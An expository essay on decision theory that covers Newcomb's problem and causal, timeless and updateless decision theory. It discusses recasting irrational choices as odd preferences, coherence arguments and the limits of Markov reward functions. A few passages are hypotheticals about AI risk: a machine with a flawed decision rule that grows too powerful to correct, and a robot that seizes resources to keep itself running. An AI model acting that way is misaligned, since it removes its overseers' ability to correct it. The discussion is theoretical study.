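# Compact and non-compact preferences: recasting a bad decision theory as a good one with strange goals

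## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent chooses, or ought to choose, when it cannot be sure what its acts will lead to. Most theories in the field separate what the agent wants from how it chooses. A *utility function* represents what the agent wants by giving each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes it prefers. The agent's *decision theory*, or *decision rule*, is the procedure that turns its beliefs and utility function into a choice. An onlooker sees only the agent's behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from a poor rule serving a simple goal or from a good rule serving a peculiar one. In August 2009, contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, argued over whether it makes sense to redescribe a bad chooser as a good chooser with odd tastes. The answer matters to anyone trying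 to infer what people value from what they do, because people make mistakes.

### Newcomb's problem

The recurring example in the 2009 argument is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put the million in the closed box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Whichever choice the agent makes, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes.

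| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Almost every theory in this area ranks acts by *expected utility*, an average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula as

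EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does A. For now, let utility simply equal dollars. The disagreement between the theories below is then entirely about how to read "on the supposition that the agent does A".

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. A CDT agent reasons that its choice now has no effect on what the predictor did earlier, so it holds the contents of the closed box fixed while it compares the two acts. Let x be the probability it gives to the million being there. Then:

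- one box: 1,000,000x
- both boxes: 1,001,000x + 1,000(1 − x) = 1,000,000x + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, for every value of x. The bottom row of the table beats the top row in each column, so the same conclusion follows without any probabilities. Decision theorists call this *dominance*. The predictor's 99% record therefore doesn't affect the comparison. A CDT agent can be nearly certain that the closed box is empty, because it knows what sort of agent it is, and it will still take both boxes, since $1,000 is better than nothing.

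Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed *timeless decision theory* (TDT). In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he summarizes it as choosing as though you control the output of the abstract computation you implement, including every other instance and simulation of it. He explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the Venusian display shows, although no signal has passed between the planets, because both machines run the same calculation. A person who hasn't worked it out is uncertain about only one thing, its result. Yudkowsky proposes that an agent should treat its own decision like that result. An accurate predictor has to run, or reason about, the same computation the agent uses to choose. So when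 a TDT agent asks "what if I take one box?", it supposes that the computation gives "one box" wherever it occurs, in the predictor's forecast as well as in the room with the boxes.

On that supposition the 99% matters a great deal:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The TDT agent takes only the closed box and leaves the $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. With the 90% predictor in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

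*Evidential decision theory*, an older rule, gives the same answer with the same arithmetic. It treats P_A(o) as an ordinary conditional probability, so an evidential agent takes one box because doing so is good news about what the closed box contains. TDT and the evidential rule give different answers when an act is bad news without being any kind of cause. Suppose that a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and that smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent that likes smoking will abstain, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Yudkowsky regards this as even crazier than two-boxing. According to the abstract of his longer paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, he wanted a theory that gives the one-box answer in Newcomb's problem and the causal answer in Solomon's Problem, which has the same structure as the smoking case.

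*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) grew out of *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a LessWrong post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer. The post treats the agent as a program S that receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output Y. The world is a larger program that calls S at one or more points. In Newcomb's problem, the world-program calls S twice, once when the predictor makes its forecast and once when the agent chooses. S has a list of world-programs and a utility function over how they run. For each possible Y, it computes how those programs would probably run if S returned Y for X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem that output is "one box", as with TDT.

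A UDT agent chooses the response to an observation that is best by its original preferences over all the programs it cares about. Unlike agents in most theories, it doesn't first condition on the observation and discard the possibilities that the observation excludes. Dai illustrates this with a second puzzle, counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that conditions on this first considers only the loss of $100 and keeps its money. A UDT agent that starts with $100 compares an average of $5,050 for agents that pay on heads with $100 for agents that refuse, so it pays.

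### The same behaviour under two descriptions

A *policy* is a complete rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it could face. In the discussion under his post, Dai pictured it as a giant lookup table with an entry for every input. A small table might have just two entries, one for Newcomb's problem as described above and one for a variant in which a coin toss, instead of a predictor, decides whether the closed box is full. The CDT agent's policy is to take both boxes in each case. The TDT agent's policy is to take one box when there is a predictor and both when there is a coin. It takes both in the coin case because the coin's result has nothing to do with the agent's computation, so taking the second box simply adds $1,000.

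Someone who has only the CDT agent's table could explain it in two ways. The obvious explanation is that the agent wants money and has a decision rule that does badly around predictors. The other is that the agent may follow TDT perfectly but like taking both boxes as well as money, and like it more than an extra $979,000 (the difference between $990,000 and $11,000). That agent also takes both boxes from the predictor and from the coin-tosser. Because the two agents have the same policy, an observer could not tell them apart in these two situations. To *recast* an agent is to replace one pairing of decision rule and utility function with a different pairing that yields the same policy.

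The second agent's tastes are strange, but the usual definition of utility doesn't exclude them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary decision theorists mostly treat utility as only a measure of preference, so a person can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners without violating the theory. The first agent cares about the final *outcome*, which is how much money it ends up with, while the second also cares about the *history*, the full sequence of what it observed and did.

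So is the two-boxer failing to get money, or succeeding at wanting something odd?

Many philosophers would reject both answers because they don't think the two-boxer has made a mistake. Wolfgang Schwarz takes this view in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent. He argues that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though most people who choose rationally leave with $1,000 and almost all who choose irrationally leave with a million. On his account, the predictor rewards irrationality, so the one-boxers' wealth is no argument for one-boxing. Yudkowsky's test is which agents end up with the money. The participants in the LessWrong exchange broadly shared that test, and by calling CDT a "bad" decision theory they took a side in a dispute that philosophers have not settled.

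### The exchange of August 2009

Dai published his post on 13 August 2009. People on the site kept mentioning TDT, but Yudkowsky had not yet written it up. Dai said he was posting partly because he had little hope of seeing a write-up soon, and a commenter asked what everybody using the name thought it meant. Yudkowsky published a summary of the theory's ingredients six days after Dai's post.

The argument about preferences started from a different puzzle, in which Dai imagined two skilled programmers who each build an AI. The AIs face challenges such as Newcomb's problem on their own. They then meet, unable to see each other's source code, in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Dai thought that human players could reasonably defect in such a game. If so, each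 programmer would want an AI that one-boxes and also defects, which seemed to require an ugly exception in the AI's decision rule. He tried to avoid the exception with an AI that does whatever its creator would have wanted, by looking up the entry that the creator would have put in the giant table. He conjectured that if the creator followed CDT, the AI would take one box, defect in the prisoner's dilemma and be *reflectively consistent*, meaning that it would have no reason, by its own standards, to replace its decision rule.

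A commenter who was in all likelihood Vladimir Nesov, whom Yudkowsky credited along with Dai for the updateless idea, replied that any mistake an agent makes can be reinterpreted as the agent's preferring things that way in that particular case. He was worried about what happens when a programmer puts a preference into a machine with a defective decision rule. Some aspects of the preference can't affect the machine's choices, so the machine acts as an ideal decision-maker would if it had a somewhat different preference from the one the programmer meant. Part of what the programmer cares about is lost, and the loss may be permanent if the machine becomes too powerful for anyone to correct. When Yudkowsky objected, Nesov explained that he had in mind the program a CDT agent would write to replace itself. As an example of how odd that program's preferences could be, he said it might prefer the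 $1,000 in any Newcomb's problem set up before midnight on 15 October 2060 and behave sensibly after that. He also said that the line between an agent's algorithm and its preference is, strictly speaking, arbitrary.

Yudkowsky thought it much more natural to describe all this as losing. A TDT agent acts so as to end up with a million dollars every time, while a CDT agent acts so as to get a million in some cases and a thousand in others. The TDT agent's behaviour follows from a "compressed", or *compact*, preference over outcomes, meaning one with a short description. A preference that the CDT agent satisfies equally well has to depend on the exact path by which the agent reached the outcome, down to the algorithm it used to decide. Such a preference is *non-compact*, because it can only be described at length, exception by exception. Yudkowsky wrote under *Towards a New Decision Theory*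 that talking this way would make "preference" and "win" so loose that the words would apply to the ripples in a pond. He called it a step backward to regard "crazy decision theories with compact preferences as sane decision theories with noncompact preferences", and asked what anyone would accomplish by it.

Nesov asked in reply how one should then regard humans. People don't run a compact decision algorithm, and their actions are a poor guide to what they prefer, yet anyone who wants to give a machine human preferences has to say what those preferences are. He thought a theory that could do this for humans would also have to give an answer for a badly designed AI, a petunia or the Sun. Yudkowsky answered that someone who regards humans as sane maximisers with crazy preferences will extract crazy preferences. Nesov said that this wasn't what he meant. By human preference he meant the preference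 of an AI that humanity would write if the writing went ideally by that AI's own standards, and he admitted that he could not yet formalise the idea.

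## How any behaviour can be written as utility maximisation

Nesov's claim in the 2009 exchange, that one can reinterpret any mistake as a preference, has a very short proof. Take any policy π, sensible or not. For each history h that the agent could have behind it, π specifies a choice, π(h). Now define a utility function over pairs of a history and a choice c:

u(h, c) = 1 if c = π(h), and u(h, c) = 0 otherwise.

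Suppose the agent makes T choices, and each has utility 1 if it matches the policy π and 0 if it doesn't. Following π gives a total utility of T, and each departure lowers the total by 1, so an agent that maximises the total follows π.

Mathematicians call a function that equals 1 where some condition holds and 0 elsewhere an *indicator function*. Here is the one for a CDT agent that might face four situations:

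| Situation | What π does | Utility of doing that | Utility of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% predictor | takes both boxes | 1 | 0 |
| The same boxes, but a coin toss decides whether the closed one is full | takes both boxes | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual mugging, after the coin lands heads | keeps the $100 | 1 | 0 |
| A stranger offers $1,000 with no conditions | accepts | 1 | 0 |

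With two options in each of four situations, there are 16 possible policies. An agent with this utility function that meets all four situations scores 4 by following the table and at most 3 by following any other policy. If the agent turned down free money instead, the 1 and the 0 in the last row would swap places and the proof would still hold.

The agent's decision rule doesn't matter either. CDT and TDT differ in what they suppose about the closed box when comparing acts, but this utility function assigns 1 to taking both boxes whether or not the million is there. An agent with these tastes therefore takes both boxes whether it follows TDT, CDT or evidential decision theory.

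The proof needs a repair when an agent's choices affect how many more choices it gets. Suppose π switches the agent off at the second step, so that following π scores 2 points. An agent that disobeys at that step, stays on and then follows π for ten more steps scores 1 + 0 + 10 = 11, so the maximiser no longer follows π. Assigning utility to the whole history fixes this. The history is worth 1 if every choice in it is the one π would have made, and 0 otherwise, so an agent that disobeys scores 0 however long it stays on. A smaller gap remains, because after a single departure from π every continuation is worth 0 and the function no longer determines what the agent would do next.

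Random behaviour also needs care. Expected utility is an average, so flipping a coin between two acts can never have a higher expected utility than the better act. A utility function can make an agent indifferent between the acts, but it can't make the agent insist on a fifty-fifty split. The usual solution is to treat the result of the coin toss as one of the agent's observations, which makes the policy deterministic.

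Daniel Dewey used the whole-history version in work connected with *Learning What to Value* (2011), a paper about how to specify goals for artificial agents. He had shown that agents built to maximise a reward signal share a characteristic pattern of behaviour, and he wanted a similar result for "observation-utility maximisers", which assign utilities to their histories of observation and action. But the construction shows that every agent behaves identically to some observation-utility maximiser, so no pattern of behaviour distinguishes these maximisers from other agents.

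One critic on LessWrong denied that this turns an arbitrary agent into a utility maximiser. The new agent runs the old one to find out what it would do, labels that act with a 1, and then picks it. The critic thought the last two steps added nothing, since the old agent had already made the choice. A defender replied that scoring the options and taking the highest-scoring one is what "utility maximiser" means. The defender is right about behaviour, which is all the proof concerns, but the critic's objection is a good reason not to read the proof as a description of how any real agent works.

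### Paying an agent to take both boxes

The indicator function leaves out money entirely, which is a suspicious feature in a description of someone choosing between boxes of cash. A more interesting recasting keeps the money and adds one odd taste. Let a TDT agent value dollars, plus a bonus worth b dollars to it for holding both boxes. Write a for the predictor's accuracy, M for the large prize and K for the small one. The agent's expected utilities are:

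- one box: aM
- both boxes: (1 − a)M + K + b

So it takes both boxes when b is greater than (2a − 1)M − K. In the standard problem this threshold is again $979,000, so an agent with a bonus of $980,000 will two-box, as a CDT agent would.

The trouble starts when the numbers change, because the CDT agent takes both boxes whatever a and M are, and the bonus needed to imitate it does not stay put:

| Predictor's accuracy | Large prize | Bonus the TDT agent needs to exceed |
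|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,000,000 | $799,000 |
| 99% | $1,000,000 | $979,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000,000 | $997,000 |
| 99% | $10,000,000 | $9,799,000 |

If the prize is $10 million, the agent with the $980,000 bonus expects $9,900,000 from taking one box. It values taking both at $1,081,000, including the bonus, so it takes only one. A slightly better predictor causes the same failure with the original prize.

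Raising the bonus to cover larger prizes makes the agent waste more money in other situations. Suppose nobody has predicted anything and the owner of the boxes charges $500,000 to take the clear one as well. A CDT agent that wants money declines, because the clear box contains only $1,000. The agent with the $980,000 bonus pays, and would pay anything below $981,000.

To imitate CDT properly, the bonus has to change with the problem, and the algebra shows how. Let the second box carry a fee f. A CDT agent values taking it at K − f. A TDT agent with the bonus values it at K − f − (2a − 1)M + b. The two agree for every fee when

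b = (2a − 1)M.

This quantity is the extra money that a TDT agent expects to find in the closed box if it is a one-boxer. CDT leaves this money out of its comparison, and the bonus cancels it. If a coin toss decides whether the box is filled, a is one half and the bonus is zero.

The formula is short, but it only covers problems structured like Newcomb's. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, a TDT agent cooperates and a CDT agent defects, so that game needs another bonus, calculated from its own payoffs. A general recipe is to give the agent a bonus for each act equal to the expected dollars that CDT calculates minus the expected dollars that TDT calculates. The TDT agent then always chooses as CDT does, but only because its utility function contains a working copy of causal decision theory. Recasting keeps the special exceptions that Dai wanted to avoid in *Towards a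 New Decision Theory*, but moves them from the decision rule to the utility function.

The method also works in reverse. Suppose a CDT agent wants money but has a penalty p, in dollars, for taking the second box. By the same comparison as before, the second box is worth K − p to the agent, so any penalty above $1,000 makes it one-box. A penalty of $1,500 therefore works for every predictor and every large prize. It is far smaller than the bonus because a CDT agent thinks its choice affects only $1,000.

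This agent's $1,500 distaste for taking the clear box fails to reproduce TDT when a coin toss, rather than a predictor, determines whether the closed box is filled. The agent leaves the $1,000 in the clear box because its distaste outweighs the money, whereas a TDT agent takes it. The penalty also fails when a predictor fills the closed box but the clear box holds $2,000. The agent then takes both boxes, which costs it $978,000 in expected money by TDT's calculation. The penalty that reproduces TDT in all these cases is (2a − 1)M, the same quantity as before, but subtracted on CDT's side of the comparison instead of added on TDT's.

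So recasting doesn't automatically favour the better decision rule. One can also describe a TDT agent as a CDT agent with a finely adjusted preference against taking second boxes.

### Shah's argument about coherence

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), used the indicator function against a common line of reasoning about advanced AI. The reasoning starts from *coherence arguments*, which try to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else follow a *dominated strategy*. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. In the classic example, the money pump, someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. After three swaps with a trader, they have the fruit they started with and three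 pennies less.

The theorem most often cited here is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which concerns *lotteries*, sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a LessWrong post, explains its conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its ranking never runs in a circle (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of some third thing doesn't change which one it prefers (independence). For example, someone who would rather bet on heads for $10,000 than on tails for $100 should still bet on heads after learning of a 3% chance that the game will be called off. Finally, a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed (continuity). For any agent that meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has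 higher expected utility.

People are also unlikely to catch a far more intelligent agent being incoherent, since the agent could spot the same failures. It seems to follow that people should model such an agent as an expected utility maximiser. This conclusion looks grim because many who worry about AI regard expected utility maximisers as dangerous.

Shah accepted most of this but objected to the last step. Every policy maximises the expected value of some utility function, so being an expected utility maximiser can't by itself make an agent dangerous. For example, a robot that twitches because a random number generator controls its motors is harmless, but it is also an expected utility maximiser if the random numbers count as observations. The worrying agents are the goal-directed ones, which steer the world toward some result.

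Someone objected that a twitching robot might still be a threat, because it can't twitch if it breaks down and so might seize resources to keep itself running. That would be true of a robot that wanted as many twitches as possible over its lifetime. The whole-history indicator function instead assigns a 1 to the robot doing exactly what its circuits make it do. A robot with this utility function also "wants to twitch" in a loose sense, but it has no reason to guard its power supply, because its circuits don't make it gather resources and doing so would score 0.

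If every policy passes, does the theorem have any content? Shah answered that most of its conditions concern probabilities. If the world is deterministic and an observer knows the agent's whole policy, only transitivity is left. The observer only sees the agent choose one complete history over others, so they can always rank that history first without creating a cycle.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez grants that Shah's argument is technically sound: all behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply being goal-directed. But Fernandez thinks Shah missed an important connection between coherence in the theorem's sense and having goals.

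In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they permit. She compared Shah's twitching agent to an airline customer who paid for several flights and ended up back at home. The airline could boast of having money-pumped the customer, but the customer wanted the trip. Grace accepted that an agent might always be like that, caring about entire histories and not about where it ends up. She claimed only that there is pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. One critic replied that a stronger argument about pressure wouldn't help much while "expected utility maximiser" still applied to everything, and that an account of what goal-directedness is was still missing.

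Yudkowsky was much less impressed with Shah's argument, and said in a later comment that it missed how the original reasoning works. One can always say that the fruit-swapper has an infinite preference for histories that contain circular trades. But if a training process scores an AI on outcomes, circular strategies will score poorly, and training will remove such preferences. He thinks natural selection did the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as though they rank their desires.

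Another commenter answered that the case for danger rests on two claims, that the agent cares about outcomes and that a highly capable agent that cares about outcomes will be frightening. Yudkowsky had given a reason to believe the first claim, and Shah's point was that some such reason is necessary. The commenter gave the example of a pretend stock market in a classroom of teenagers who don't care about ending up with play money but love making the prices spell out 69 and 666, so easy profits would go untaken. A third person objected that these teenagers would soon run out of money and leave the trading to players with more coherent habits.

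That objection seems right about markets, but it depends on the rule that players with no money can't trade. Yudkowsky's reply likewise depends on what developers reward. These assumptions about an agent's surroundings may well be true, but they don't follow from the theorem. Shah later wrote that he thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents, and that he objected to presenting an intuition as though mathematics had proved it.

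*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects to the same arguments on different grounds. It argues that none of the theorems links an agent's preferences to whether it can be exploited. Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee some agents a loss, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does concern preferences, but it shows that an agent who violates any of its four conditions cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, not that the agent can be exploited.

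That last point is consistent with the indicator function, which can represent any agent. The theorem concerns an agent's preferences among all lotteries, including comparisons it will never have to make, whereas the indicator function only has to match what the agent does. Someone who can't rank two job offers has incomplete preferences and so fails the theorem's first condition. They will still take one of the jobs or neither, and the indicator function assigns 1 to whatever they do.

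### A description that predicts nothing

One must already know π to write down the indicator function. Suppose an observer has watched the CDT agent in the first three situations in the table and wants to know whether it will accept the stranger's $1,000. The indicator function assigns 1 to whatever the agent will do, which the observer doesn't know. A function that assigns 1 to "accept" and one that assigns 1 to "refuse" both fit the three observations.

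By contrast, the plain description that the agent wants money and follows CDT implies that the agent will accept. It also implies what the agent will do if the clear box holds $2,000 or the coin is biased, and a single refusal of free money would count against it. Even the description of a TDT agent with a $980,000 bonus can be tested. It fits the standard Newcomb's problem, but it implies one-boxing when the prize is $10 million, so a CDT agent's two-boxing there refutes it. Each time someone adjusts the bonus to fit another case after seeing the result, the description becomes more like the indicator function.

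The economist Eduardo Zambrano proved a version of this for an observer who sees only a sequence of actions. According to Zambrano (2005), how much the hypothesis of expected utility maximisation predicts depends on what the observer knows about the agent's situation. If the observer knows nothing about the agent's payoffs or beliefs, any sequence of actions is consistent with the hypothesis. The proof doesn't require strange tastes. Suppose a man takes an umbrella on some days and leaves it at home on others, with no visible pattern. His behaviour maximises expected utility if he likes having the umbrella in the rain, likes being without it in the sun, and expected rain on exactly the days he took it, whatever the actual weather. An observer can therefore excuse odd behaviour by adjusting the agent's beliefs as well as its goals. Zambrano's result also suggests a remedy, which is to find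 out about the beliefs or the goals independently.

The indicator function also makes mistakes impossible, because an agent described this way gets maximum utility whatever it does. If a one-boxer trips and knocks the second box into their bag, the trip is included in π and so counts as something they wanted. Yudkowsky's pond also gets maximum utility, given a rule for how its surface responds to every disturbance.

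*Why you must maximize expected utility* raises the same difficulty with an everyday example. Alice gives Bob a larger bonus because she could have recommended him for a project he would have loved, but didn't. If she can count "a larger bonus when I could have recommended him" as a separate option, decision theory may not constrain her at all. The post proposes limiting what can count as part of an outcome.

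Observing an agent for longer doesn't solve the problem, because it only reveals more of π, and we can extend the indicator function to match. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer the rewards an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. They found that when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is, watching its policy in more environments cannot remove the ambiguity.

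## What the utility function may depend on, and when recasting fails

The indicator function can reproduce any policy because it scores whole histories, including the acts in them, but a utility function that depends on less information often can't. Suppose Ann presses a red button that pays $9 instead of a green button that pays $10, but takes the $10 when offered $9 or $10 in cash. If her utility depends only on how much money she ends up with, her first choice requires u($9) > u($10) and her second requires u($10) > u($9), and no function satisfies both. The contradiction goes away if the outcome includes the colour of the button, because "$9 from the red button" can then rank above "$10 from the green button".

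*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is about AI systems that optimise an imperfect stand-in for their designers' goals. It calls reward functions "consequentialist" when they depend on the outcome and not on how it came about. Ann has no consequentialist utility function in this sense, although her habit is easy to describe.

Sometimes the utility function must depend on more than the act. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. If her utility depends only on who gets the treat, the toss is worth the average of the two results, so it can't be better than both. She can strictly prefer the toss only if "Ben got it because the coin landed tails" and "Ben got it because his mother picked him" count as different outcomes.

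So recasting is certain to work only if utility may depend on the whole history, including what the agent did and how it came to do it. Yudkowsky complained about this dependence in 2009.

### Three cities and a taxi

Consider a traveller who would rather be in San Francisco than San Jose, rather in San Jose than Berkeley, and rather in Berkeley than San Francisco. A utility function over cities would need

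u(San Francisco) > u(San Jose) > u(Berkeley) > u(San Francisco),

which makes u(San Francisco) greater than itself. If each taxi ride costs $50, this is the money pump again, at $150 a loop.

But perhaps the traveller just likes taxis. If a ride is worth $60 to them wherever it goes, each leg of the loop leaves them $10 better off by their own standards. Their utility function now covers journeys as well as destinations, and their choices over that larger set of outcomes are consistent, because preferring a ride to no ride isn't circular.

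Recasting the traveller as someone who likes taxis predicts that they will also pay to go round the loop in the opposite direction, but the original traveller, once in San Francisco, would refuse a ride to San Jose. The original traveller would also accept free teleportation to Berkeley, which someone who just likes taxis would have no reason to accept. To match the original traveller in these cases too, the utility function must reward three of the six possible routes, by any means of transport. That preference is still consistent, but there is much less reason to believe anyone has it.

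Some preference cycles don't look like mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up delivers a slightly stronger electric shock and pays him $10,000, and he can never turn the dial back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so it seems reasonable for him to prefer each setting to the one before. Yet setting 1,000 is agony, and it also seems reasonable for him to prefer setting 0 to setting 1,000 and $10 million. Adding preferences can't remove this cycle, so he can become an expected utility maximiser only if he gives up a preference he has or someone redescribes the outcomes, for example by counting "stopped at 400 after refusing an easy $10,000" as worse than just being at 400.

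### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published a different kind of difficulty in 1953. It involves two separate choices between lotteries, A or B and then C or D. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
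| B | $500 million | nothing | $100 million |
| C | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| D | $500 million | nothing | nothing |

It seems reasonable to prefer A to B, because A is a sure fortune and B carries a risk of getting nothing. It also seems reasonable to prefer D to C, because a 10% chance of $500 million looks better than an 11% chance of $100 million. Let x be the utility of $500 million, y the utility of $100 million and z the utility of nothing. Then:

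- preferring A to B requires 0.11y + 0.89y > 0.10x + 0.01z + 0.89y, so 0.11y > 0.10x + 0.01z
- preferring D to C requires 0.10x + 0.01z + 0.89z > 0.11y + 0.89z, so 0.10x + 0.01z > 0.11y

These inequalities contradict each other whatever the values of x, y and z. Saying that a fifth hundred million matters less than the first doesn't help, since that only changes x. In the table, the last column is the same for A and B, and the same for C and D. If you cover it up, A looks the same as C, and B the same as D. The choices therefore violate the independence condition, under which a shared column shouldn't affect the choice.

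The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed that the outcomes contain more than money. Someone who chose B and drew ticket 11 has nothing and also knows that they turned down a certain $100 million. Let that disappointment cost d. Someone who loses in lottery D gave up only an 11% chance, so suppose that they feel no such disappointment. The conditions become:

- A over B: 0.11y > 0.10x + 0.01(z − d)
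- D over C: 0.10x + 0.01z > 0.11y

These are compatible if d is large enough. If we set z at 0 and y at 1, x is how many times better $500 million is than $100 million. Preferring D to C then requires x to be above 1.1, and preferring A to B requires d to be above 10x − 11. If x is 1.11, d has to be above 0.1. If x is 1.2, d has to be above 1, which means that the disappointment of missing the sure prize outweighs the value of winning $100 million. If x is 2, d has to be above 9.

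This explanation fits some people better than others, and one could check it by asking them how they feel about losing. Paul Weirich's version is harder to check. He suggested that the value of a sum depends partly on the risks taken to get it, whatever the gambler feels.

### What a step-by-step reward can express

Computer scientists have studied the same limits in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual reward function is *Markov*, meaning it assigns a number to the latest step alone (the state the agent was in, the act it chose, and perhaps where that led), regardless of the history before it. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that maximising expected total reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes.

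Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no Markov reward function. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent walks through two rooms and presses a red or a green button in each, and its designer wants one press of each colour. Suppose the reward is *a* for red and *b* for green in the first room, and *c* for red and *d* for green in the second.

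| Presses | Total reward | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| red, green | a + d | yes |
| green, red | b + c | yes |
| red, red | a + c | no |
| green, green | b + d | no |

The two wanted totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unwanted totals. The two wanted behaviours therefore can't both score higher than the two unwanted ones. A reward function with access to the history can make them do so by giving a reward of 1 for the second press if its colour differs from the first.

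Another task on the list is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent's position doesn't show which way it was going. In a further example, the reward function must favour one policy over another when the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Even the indicator function can't do that, because both policies produce the same history.

To test how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward function could rank every acceptable policy above all the others. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no such reward function, and these sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. But even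 when a task has a suitable reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single function that works in all of them, which was also the problem with the bonus for taking both boxes.

Whether a Markov reward function can express a task depends on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that if a task is just a single policy that maps each state to one act, then some Markov reward function always makes it optimal. They call this version of the problem trivial, and the reward function resembles the indicator function. They prefer to treat a task as a ranking of all policies, because training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, and the reward function should also correctly rank the policies it does find. They show that Markov rewards cannot meet this stricter standard for most tasks of three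 kinds.

Recasting works for tasks with several objectives only if the designer wants a fixed weighted sum of them. Suppose a designer scores policies on safety and speed and cares about whichever score is lower. A policy scoring (5, 5) should then beat both (10, 0) and (0, 10). With weight v on safety and w on speed, beating (10, 0) requires 5v + 5w > 10v, so w > v. Beating (0, 10) requires v > w, so no fixed weights give the designer's ranking.

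Caution about risk causes trouble for a different reason. Someone might prefer a reliable 5 points to a 50% chance of 11. Economists usually model this with a utility function that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root. A first win of 100 points then adds 10 to utility and a second adds only about 4, so the value of a win depends on earlier winnings, which a Markov reward function doesn't track. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the discount rates people normally use, changing the Markov reward without reordering any histories can only multiply the total reward by a positive constant and add a constant.

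The remaining kind concerns what an agent *could* do. "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep the option of returning, even if it never uses it. In any one environment, a designer could list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them. But that list would be wrong in a different environment, and no single reward function works in all of them.

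Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a reward function exists. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are enough. The reward at each step is the amount by which that step raised the utility of the history so far. Markov rewards need a fifth condition, which implies that an earlier step can make later events matter less but can't reverse a preference between them. The two-button task violates it, because after red the designer prefers green and after green the designer prefers red.

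Computing history-based rewards may require complete memory of everything that has happened. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and concluded that none is both expressive enough to dominate the others and easy to optimise with current techniques. A longer memory also doesn't help when someone can't compare two values at all, such as a judge who can't rank justice against mercy. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis is limited to goals that exclude incomparable and incommensurable values.

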